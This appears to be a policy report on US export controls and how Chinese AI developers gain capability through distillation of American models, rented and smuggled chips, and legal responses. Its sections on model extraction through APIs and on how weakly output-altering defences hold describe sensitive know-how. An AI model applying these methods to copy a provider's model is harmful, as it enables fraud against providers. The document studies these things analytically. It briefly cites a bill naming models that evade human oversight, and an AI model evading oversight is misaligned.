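The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy, not merely a supplement to it. The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. But billions of tokens is small next to the trillions used in a model's basic training. The scale and sophistication show that the companies badly wanted the answers. Showing how much the answers contributed would require comparing models trained with and without them.

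Some details are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek took data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of those models came out after the original R1, and three of the eight (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were not released until August or September 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year. If so, the list of models is poor evidence about the original R1, which caused the alarm in Washington. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence, so Moonshot did not need a fraudulent account to use it.

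The advisory also says that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been available for three days before the June shutdown, and it returned in the same month that officials tested K3. If the accusation is right, Fable's answers can only have gone into the last stages of K3's training. That would fit the view that distillation adds particular skills to an already strong model, and it would show how soon after a model's release a rival can start distilling it.

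The agencies have sources that the companies lack, such as intercepted communications, and can combine reports from several providers, so they may well know more than they published. Readers outside the government can't check that, and the dates give some reason for caution about the details.

### What Chinese documents show

Reuters examined what Chinese researchers had written about their own work, reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne carried the review in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

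In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had chosen about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. An Alibaba team reported in April 2025 that it had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents, using plans generated by GPT-4o.

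A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on an American model's outputs appeals to Chinese teams because the model answers a difficult question once, at some expense, and the team can then use the answer repeatedly.

Papers like these show that the practice exists, because the people who did the work describe it themselves. They are less useful for judging the secret campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, because people who open fraudulent accounts are unlikely to publish papers about it. The two kinds of conduct may also differ legally. Toner points out that academics routinely distil commercial models and that people in the field largely accept this if the result won't compete with the original. Alibaba's paper is harder to excuse on that ground, because Qwen competes with OpenAI's models.

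According to AsiaOne, government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distil American models. The Shanghai researchers themselves worried that relying too much on distillation would stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### How much ability passes through text

Laboratory experiments can measure things that field reports can't, because the experimenter controls both the teacher model and the student model trained on its outputs. Some APIs hide most of a model's probabilities, returning scores for only the 5 or 20 most likely tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the model from being copied in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*.

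They first worked out how much this conceals. Suppose that the vocabulary has V tokens and the API reveals raw scores for the top K. A token's weight is e raised to the power of its score, and its probability is its share of all the weights. The customer knows the total weight of the revealed tokens, Z, and the lowest revealed score, τ. Every hidden token has a score of τ or less, so the largest share of the probability that the hidden tokens could hold is

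U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ).

For a small Qwen3 model with a 151,936-token vocabulary, U averaged 0.91 when the API revealed 20 scores and still averaged 0.81 when it revealed 100, so the customer remains very unsure of the full list. This is a worst case, because some APIs report probabilities instead of raw scores. The customer would then know how much probability the hidden tokens held, which was about 18% on average.

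Nie and colleagues then measured how much skill passed from a teacher model to its students. To make the teacher, they trained Qwen3 on school mathematics problems, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from the version without this training, and the aim was for them to recover the 40.6-point gain.

| What the student could learn from | Student's test score | Share of the teacher's gain recovered |
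|---|---|---|
| The top-scoring tokens only | 8.8% | 12% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 written answers with working | 43.0% | 96% |

Text did better than the full probabilities, even though the probabilities contain more information about each token. This is because the students in the first two rows saw the teacher's probabilities only for text it had been given, and never saw it solve a problem, while those in the last row had the teacher's own solutions. For mathematics at least, the sequence of steps mattered more than fine detail about any one token. The contrast was smaller on a programming task, where students recovered a little under half of the gain from either kind of probabilities and all of it from written answers.

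The 96% shouldn't be read as the share of Claude that a Chinese company could copy. The teacher had only 600 million weights, and the student was an identical model without the extra training, so it had room for everything the teacher had learned. The skill was narrow, and Nie and colleagues had added it themselves. They describe the setting as close to an upper bound and leave open how much passes between models of different families or sizes. Their result does show that hiding the probabilities gives little protection to a provider that still sells the text.

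### How well defences have held

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine defences that alter or shorten a model's answers before the customer sees them. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and the student was an older Qwen model with 7 billion that trained on 10,000 of the teacher's answers. For each defence, Jiang compared the student's performance in mathematics, programming and conversation with that of a student trained without any defence, making 27 comparisons in all.

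The only large effect came from withholding the teacher's reasoning, which cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its programming score. In the other 26 comparisons, students kept at least 93% of the undefended score. The student's training was about as simple as possible, since it took each answer once and trained on it as it came, so a determined company would presumably lose even less performance. However, both models came from the same family, and a defence might work better between unrelated models.

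Libon and colleagues explain why claims that a defence works need care. They re-examined a published defence that had looked effective and found that small, realistic changes in what the attacker could do were enough to reverse that conclusion. They worry that lawyers and officials will rely on a defence that has been tested only against weak attackers.

Providers therefore depend mainly on spotting suspicious customers. This can work, as when Anthropic detected MiniMax in the middle of a campaign, but 13 million exchanges had taken place by the time Anthropic reported the case. Just Security notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Toner warns that stricter detection would also block some honest customers.

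OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share some information about such campaigns. Toner told the senators that the companies' lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust liability, and asked the Justice Department to clarify what it allows.

### Main cause or one of several

Chinese models have come closer to American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it is one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

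Toner is closer to the second view. She told the senators that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason for China's progress, and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that this progress rests solely on theft. All of these people are judging from the outside or speaking anonymously. The developers could settle the matter by training the same model with and without American models' answers, but they have no reason to publish the result.

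A White House memo of 23 April 2026 is in tension with the official's claim. In it, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distilled models don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reports that he also argued that such models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If so, distillation may have narrowed the gap in test scores more than the gap in ability. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that Kratsios doubted whether the abilities of distilled models would last as detection methods improve.

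Part of the disagreement is about whether Chinese laboratories could replace distillation if it stopped, even if it contributes a great deal to their models. The Zyphra developer thinks they could pay experts in China to write good training examples, and that they distil because it is far cheaper and easier. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories such as Moonshot and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a complete block would raise Chinese developers' costs and delay them by some months. A delay of a few months matters a good deal when the leading models change so quickly.

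The Chinese government rejects the accusation. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting a model's outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitments.

Beijing's public language was harsher after the September advisory. China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

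The ministry is right about the technique, which Google uses to make the cheaper Flash versions of its large Gemini models. But Google is copying its own models, so this doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that in July the ministry accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, finds borrowing in both directions, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese developers had published those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic had tried to stop Chinese companies from using its models.

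### Contract terms and the law

No general law in the United States or China forbids training one model on another's answers, but providers restrict it by contract. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. An American court's judgment for breach of these terms would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

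In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert (2026) objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it conflates a training method that every laboratory uses with abuses such as using false identities and bypassing a model's safeguards. The distinction matters for any new law because a ban on distillation itself would affect university researchers and American start-ups, while a ban on obtaining access by fraud would not.

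Existing criminal law might cover the fraud. Just Security considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, a more direct fit than trade secret law, since the companies used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. Whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is an open question. Because a provider sells them to millions of people, prosecutors would have to argue that a huge, systematic collection of answers reveals something no single answer does. They would also struggle to bring anyone in China to trial under either law.

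Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens national security or foreign policy. If that failed, the President could impose financial sanctions, first on individuals and the operators of proxy services, and eventually on the laboratories. When the proposal appeared in 2026, companies that had distilled American models had faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences.

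The US government has since done more to publicise the problem than to punish it. The Kratsios memo promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, but Lawfare didn't expect this to frighten Chinese laboratories. Lambert wrote in May that alarm about distillation was driving bills in Congress and an executive order. The September advisory gave recommendations to American developers but imposed no penalty on the six companies it named. In mid-November, AsiaOne still described distillation as legal.

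The Entity List has already been partly tested against distillation. BIS added Zhipu to the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the company, now called Z.AI, had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

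## How much the routes supply

Chips do the same work for a Chinese company whether it buys, rents or smuggles them, so researchers can compare these routes on one scale. They measure chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. The B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export rules, counts as 0.15.

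A country's usable computing, C, is then a sum:

C = D + L + F + R + S

D is the country's domestic chips, L its lawful imports, F the chips its companies' foreign subsidiaries have bought, R the capacity its companies rent abroad, and S the smuggled chips.

### Filling in the sum for China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which appeared in spring 2026, gives figures for four of the five terms.

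| Term | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Rented capacity | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk expresses 90% confidence in the last range, whose ends are the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high figures. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors were unrelated, the 90% range would be narrower, at roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

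A second writer started from demand, estimating how much computing China's developers need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. However, ChinaTalk concedes that the second method involves even more guesswork than the first.

**Lawful imports** are the most reliably known quantity, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of the total comes from about 1.5 million H20s. The H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model because of its high memory bandwidth, so the unit understates its value for that purpose.

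The table leaves out the H200s that the United States began allowing into China in December 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November 2026. They provided about 40,000 H100e, adding perhaps 1.4% to China's total. American licensing is only part of the explanation for this small number, because Beijing also decides what comes in. IST points out that Beijing can approve imports selectively or require buyers to take domestic chips as well.

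Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic figure. That figure relies on published specifications, and few outsiders have tested how well Huawei's chips perform in large clusters. Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations projected Huawei's output using assumptions it considered very aggressive: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's would grow faster.

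**Rented capacity** is the largest and least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk added up the clusters it knew of, using a wide range where nobody has published a cluster's size, and then applied a multiplier for clusters it had missed. The biggest unknown is a ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

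*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets much wider limits, estimating that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100e from the main American cloud companies. The analysis starts from the roughly 16 million H100e those companies hold and allows for what American laboratories rent. The upper figure is a ceiling, and nobody seems to believe that China rents close to that much, but officials couldn't rule it out from their own records. In August 2026 BIS was still trying to map what Chinese firms rent abroad (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

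ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of long-distance communication delays. This seems wrong for a single big cluster. During training the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so the distance from Johor to Beijing hardly matters. Delays would matter if the million rented chips were scattered over hundreds of small sites.

There is almost no evidence of how many chips **foreign subsidiaries** have bought. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relays an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" that one source gave the *South China Morning Post*. The number refers to chips in the headline but to servers in the text, an eightfold difference if each server holds eight chips. ChinaTalk's rental figure also includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad themselves,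 so adding a separate figure for subsidiaries would double-count some machines.

### Estimating what smugglers hide

The most careful estimate of smuggling comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first is a list of alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which adds up to about 282,000 H100e. Half of that comes from the prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and another 111,000 from Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounts the list for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate far more than the discount. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. If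 investigators had firmly established 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at 10%.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market vendors that reporters had found in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the list of cases. Both methods estimate the same smuggled chips, the first as they leave the legal supply chain and the second as they are sold, so Epoch AI averages the results instead of adding them.

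The agreement between the published estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's smuggling figure starts from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used parts of the same estimate in its vendor model. The estimates also change a lot as new cases are reported. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

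Trade statistics offer a partly separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) treats the difference as consistent with smuggling, though mismatched customs records can't establish much more than that.

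In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) compare what Taiwan reports sending to China with what China reports as made in Taiwan. They also find that the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers. They infer that at least $11 billion of AI hardware took this kind of route in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, or some 550,000 H100e if they were all B200s.

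The same article says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so that would be at least 1.1 million H100e. This is well above Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range, and it covers most of an additional year. Much of the evidence is in data the firm sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

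In *Covert Compute* (2026), the research organisation C4ADS searched public records for individual chips and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These sums are far smaller than the billions in the other estimates, though C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. The findings are useful because they show who the buyers are. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry, and a few dozen chips can matter to a weapons laboratory even if they make no difference to the national total.

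### Counting the same chip twice

The same chips can easily be counted as both rented and smuggled, as Megaspeed's case shows. According to Grunewald, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of them. A researcher who used the import figure to estimate renting and the 50,000 missing chips to estimate smuggling would count those 50,000 twice. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. If so, they belong only under renting, and Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling shrinks by almost two fifths.

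Two unnamed people also said that the former Megaspeed executive at the centre of the Nvidia scandal helped to move about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. Grunewald doesn't know how many of these chips are also counted in Megaspeed's own purchases. No one can tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in Chinese markets came from the Supermicro scheme, either.

A chip can be both rented and smuggled. Chinese financing filings suggest that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Surveys of Moonshot's rental contracts and of smuggling would both count those servers.

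### Taking the rented chips away

The table below uses ChinaTalk's figures to show how much computing capacity China would have left if it lost all or half of its rented capacity. Amounts are in millions of H100e.

| Assumption | Total now | All rented chips gone | Half of them gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate low | 1.75 | 1.15 (−34%) | 1.45 (−17%) |
| Central estimates | 2.84 | 1.82 (−36%) | 2.33 (−18%) |
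| Every estimate high | 4.82 | 3.02 (−37%) | 3.92 (−19%) |
| Renting low, the rest high | 3.62 | 3.02 (−17%) | 3.32 (−8%) |
| Renting high, the rest low | 2.95 | 1.15 (−61%) | 2.05 (−31%) |

The loss stays at a little over a third in the first three rows only because all the terms rise and fall together in them. When renting is low and the other routes are high, or the reverse, the loss ranges from a sixth to three fifths. A loss of half may be the more realistic case, since the November 2026 rule still allows licensed deals and small ones.

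Renting is likely to matter more for the future growth of China's computing power than for what it has now. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of American press reports, gives estimates made in October by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. On the trend before the rule, China's total would have grown from 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027. The rented part would have grown from 1 million to 2.8 million, supplying more than 40% of the increase. Without any rented computing, the total at the end of 2027 would be 6 million, still well above the 4.6 million of a year earlier.

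The institute also estimates that 24% of Chinese computing is rented and 22% smuggled. The Korean headline's claim that China depends on Nvidia chips for 46% of its computing comes from adding these two shares. The true dependence must be higher, because the sum leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally.

### Against American capacity

Published ratios of American to Chinese computing vary. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

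The size of the American lead in AI computing can depend heavily on whose chips are counted. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's tracked AI computing at the end of 2025, or about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about a million, excluding smuggled and rented chips. The five American companies therefore owned about 14 times as much. The ratio falls to five to one if China's total is instead ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e of usable computing, but this comparison counts a chip that an American company owns and ByteDance rents on both sides.

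Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates the ratio of chips installed in the United States to all those available to Chinese firms. It finds that the 2027 ratio would double from six to 12 if officials stopped uncontrolled renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. Assuming American capacity is unchanged, this implies that those three sources supply about half of China's computing, which is close to the Institute for Progress's figure. Under the same policy, the 2030 ratio could be anywhere from five to 17, depending mostly on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

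The Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have had 21 to 49 times as much of the computing produced in 2026 as China. The higher figure assumes that developers use the 4-bit arithmetic at which Blackwell chips are fastest. The advantage across all chips in use would be smaller for several years, because the total includes chips already in place.

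### Why shares, licences and subscriptions don't fit the sum

MGX's stake in OpenAI comes with no known right to chips, so it counts as zero H100e. If the stake helped Abu Dhabi get chip licences, the licensed chips would count as imports.

A technology licence can add to a country's computing indirectly. Hygon, which began with a processor design licensed from AMD, has sold about 160,000 AI accelerators. ChinaTalk counts these as domestic chips and puts their total computing power at roughly 27,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The share attributable to AMD's technology is unknown.

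Subscriptions and API use have a price, so they can be converted into an equivalent number of chips, but that number is a poor measure of the benefit. ByteDance spends about $1 billion a year with Microsoft. If all of that went on renting chips at three dollars an hour, it would keep about 38,000 running all year, a little over 1% of China's total. This understates the benefit because ByteDance is paying for answers from a model that someone else spent billions of dollars developing, and 38,000 chips couldn't produce those answers without the model. It also overstates the benefit, because ByteDance can't use the chips behind the API to run its own training jobs. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

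### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers have several times less computing power, yet their best models trail by months. Kyle Chan estimated the lag at several months in testimony in April 2026. In November, Wang estimated it at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. These estimates don't share a common method, so they don't establish that the gap grew during the year.

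Benchmark scores can make the same gap look almost negligible. Pantheon Insights puts the difference between the best American and the best Chinese model in March 2026 at only 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 10 points two years earlier. Score differences shrink as models approach full marks. If one model scored 95% and another 92.3%, the second would make about 50% more mistakes than the first.

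The British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 used harder tests and found a wider gap. In the simulated network attack described earlier, the model got about 60% as far as the leading American ones (step 17 against 28.5). It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The best earlier model with published weights had scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20.

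Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is imprecise because it comes from one set of 41 tasks. The score also measures only hacking, so a developer that had put little effort into that skill could score badly and still be close behind in programming or mathematics.

### The world without controls

None of these gaps measures what the controls have achieved, because nobody can observe where Chinese models would stand without them. Suppose that Chinese models trail by seven months. If they would have trailed by two months without the controls, the controls have added five months to the gap. If a shortage of money would have kept them seven months behind anyway, the controls have added nothing. And if Chinese developers would otherwise have been in the lead, even a one-month gap would be a considerable success for the policy.

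Spending is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap in computing. Caixin Global (2026) reports a forecast by the credit-rating agency Moody's that China's leading technology companies will invest $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. The six largest American cloud companies were on course to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, roughly five times as much, which is close to the ratio of computing. The controls also affect spending, since a company can't invest in chips that nobody is allowed to sell it. Moody's also points to smaller revenues and weaker finances, which Chinese companies would have had even without the controls.

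The controls may even have helped to narrow the gap in one respect. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports the view that export restrictions and tighter financing pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. Training on American models' answers, known as distillation, presumably narrows the gap too. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil.

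Prices are better evidence of whether the controls restrict supply. If Chinese companies could easily get all the chips they wanted, they wouldn't pay smugglers a large premium. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at up to twice the manufacturer's. In one case a broker resold $180 million of chips for $230 million, and in another about $50 million of chips sold for $103 million. A buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same budget, so the controls reduce what Chinese companies can buy even when smuggling succeeds. Some of the premium may come from China's own restrictions on importing the H20, which it imposed after Washington allowed the imports again in July 2025.

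Developers' statements about shortages are also useful because developers can say which constraint they ran into. According to 정, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad, because Chinese chips can't make up the difference. Moonshot knows its own plans, so its estimate is close to the comparison that outsiders can't make. But it is still a forecast, and a company that wants more state support or looser US controls has a reason to be pessimistic in public.

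Z.AI was reportedly having trouble finishing GLM-5.5, a model due in November. The new rule can't be the whole cause, because existing rental services may continue until 17 February. But Nanos and colleagues cite reports that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

The February deadline should provide better evidence than any so far. If it cuts off some Chinese developers while others keep their access to computing, because they own chips or their providers get licences, researchers can compare how quickly the two groups release new models. The comparison will be fairer if the groups had similar budgets beforehand. It also depends on BIS publishing which licences it grants, or on the companies disclosing what they lost.

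## Whether these routes defeat the purpose of restriction

Whether a workaround defeats a restriction depends on the restriction's purpose. If the United States wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons laboratories, a few dozen smuggled processors count as a failure. That number hardly matters if the purpose is for American companies to train the best models, but a million rented processors do. American officials and legislators have given at least four purposes for the restrictions, sometimes more than one in the same press release.

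### Four purposes, and how they conflict

BIS has always put military use first. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden also stressed security when they introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act. According to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the bill gives three examples of high-risk activity: surveillance that undermines human rights, offensive hacking, and training models that could enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks or systems that evade human oversight.

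A broader purpose is to slow Chinese AI developers, whatever their models are for. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes one aim of the rules since 2022 as choking off China's access to "the future of AI".

Others want to protect American business. Wyden said keeping the best chips from unfriendly governments was key to America's "global economic competitiveness". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

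Finally, a government can trade a restriction for concessions. Tan (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the Trump administration kept its access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending newly expanded export rules. Tan adds that a law allowing BIS to control rented chips would be useful as a threat even if BIS never wrote a rule under it.

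| Purpose | What counts as success | What undermines it most |
|---|---|---|
| Denying military use | Chinese forces can't get even small numbers of chips | Smuggling, and models that anyone can download |
| Slowing rival developers | Chinese laboratories have far less computing than American ones | Large-scale renting |
| Keeping a commercial lead | Customers choose American models and chips | Distillation, and the loss of Chinese chip buyers |
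| Holding a bargaining tool | Beijing wants something that Washington can grant or withhold | Good Chinese chips |

These purposes conflict. A control is useful in bargaining only if the government is willing to give it up, but the government shouldn't give up a control that keeps chips out of weapons laboratories. American companies also want different things, because Nvidia gains from selling to China while American model developers gain if their Chinese competitors lack chips. In October 2023, Paul Scharre of CNAS described the government's task as a "difficult balancing act" between cutting China off and not unduly constraining American businesses. IST similarly complains that the H200 policy of January 2026 creates ambiguity while adding to the chips available for Chinese models.

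Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act reply that military and civilian AI can't be separated in China. Four of them, including Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote to Senate leaders in February 2026. ARI (2026) cites a Georgetown study of thousands of AI contracts from China's People's Liberation Army, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. If the army buys from ordinary companies, slowing those companies also slows the army. But the figure doesn't measure how important each company's supplies were, or show that any of the companies used rented American chips.

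### Is restriction futile?

Critics of the controls seldom say outright that restricting access is futile, but their complaints add up to an argument with three premises:

1. Chinese companies can get practical access to advanced AI despite the controls.
2. Practical access does for them what possession would do.
3. The United States can't close the routes at a cost it is willing to bear.

The history of the controls partly supports the claim that access is available. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says developers could make up for weaker chips under the 2022 rule by using far more of them. BIS had also relied heavily on a limit on how fast chips exchange data with each other, which a manufacturer could get round by understating the speed or by selling chips whose speed the buyer could change later. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese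 chipmaker SMIC, although the controls had aimed to hold Chinese factories at the older 14- to 16-nanometre level.

These routes provide some access, but it may not be enough. CSIS acknowledges that using masses of weaker chips may be "radically inefficient". ARI quotes a vice president of Tencent's cloud business as calling the shortage of graphics cards and computing the company's most severe problem in developing AI. But every developer wants more chips than it has, so the complaint alone doesn't establish that the controls caused the shortage. The black-market premium described earlier is better evidence of their effect.

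Whether access can replace possession depends on the use. Tan writes that rented chips are more than enough for training leading models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical chips. A drone, for example, needs results faster than a distant data centre can return them.

Despite that distinction, renting can still contribute to the uses for which Tan considers it unsuitable. A company can train a model on rented chips, bring the weights home and adapt a smaller version for a weapon. The weapon needs its own chip, but probably a modest one, and a Chinese chip may be good enough. A hosted model such as Claude is much less useful for this, since its provider never hands over the weights.

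The first two premises are therefore roughly true of renting chips to train models, and only partly true of the other routes.

### What it costs to close the routes

**Enforcement** is the most immediate problem. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already barely has the resources to enforce the hardware rules on exporters. For rented chips, cloud companies would do most of the checking. Crowell & Moring tells clients that they should expect to verify foreign customers and document individual transactions if the Remote Access Security Act becomes law.

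Those checks have to work on arrangements like Alibaba's. Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company that it ultimately owned through a Cayman Islands entity, according to documents described in The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Alibaba had no legal need to hide at the time, and a company that did would presumably try harder.

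Host governments may not know much more than BIS does. In December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of who was importing the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked Washington for the names. His ministry had to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

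A narrower rule would take fewer resources to enforce. Tan suggests starting with companies on the Entity List, auditing customers whose use passes a threshold, and examining licence applications only for clusters large enough to train a leading model. BIS could move in that direction by raising its limit tenfold, to 120 million TPP, or about 3,300 B200s. Tencent's deal for 15,000 chips would still need a licence, but INF Tech's deal for 2,300 would not. BIS would have far fewer small customers to investigate, but companies like INF Tech could train quite capable models.

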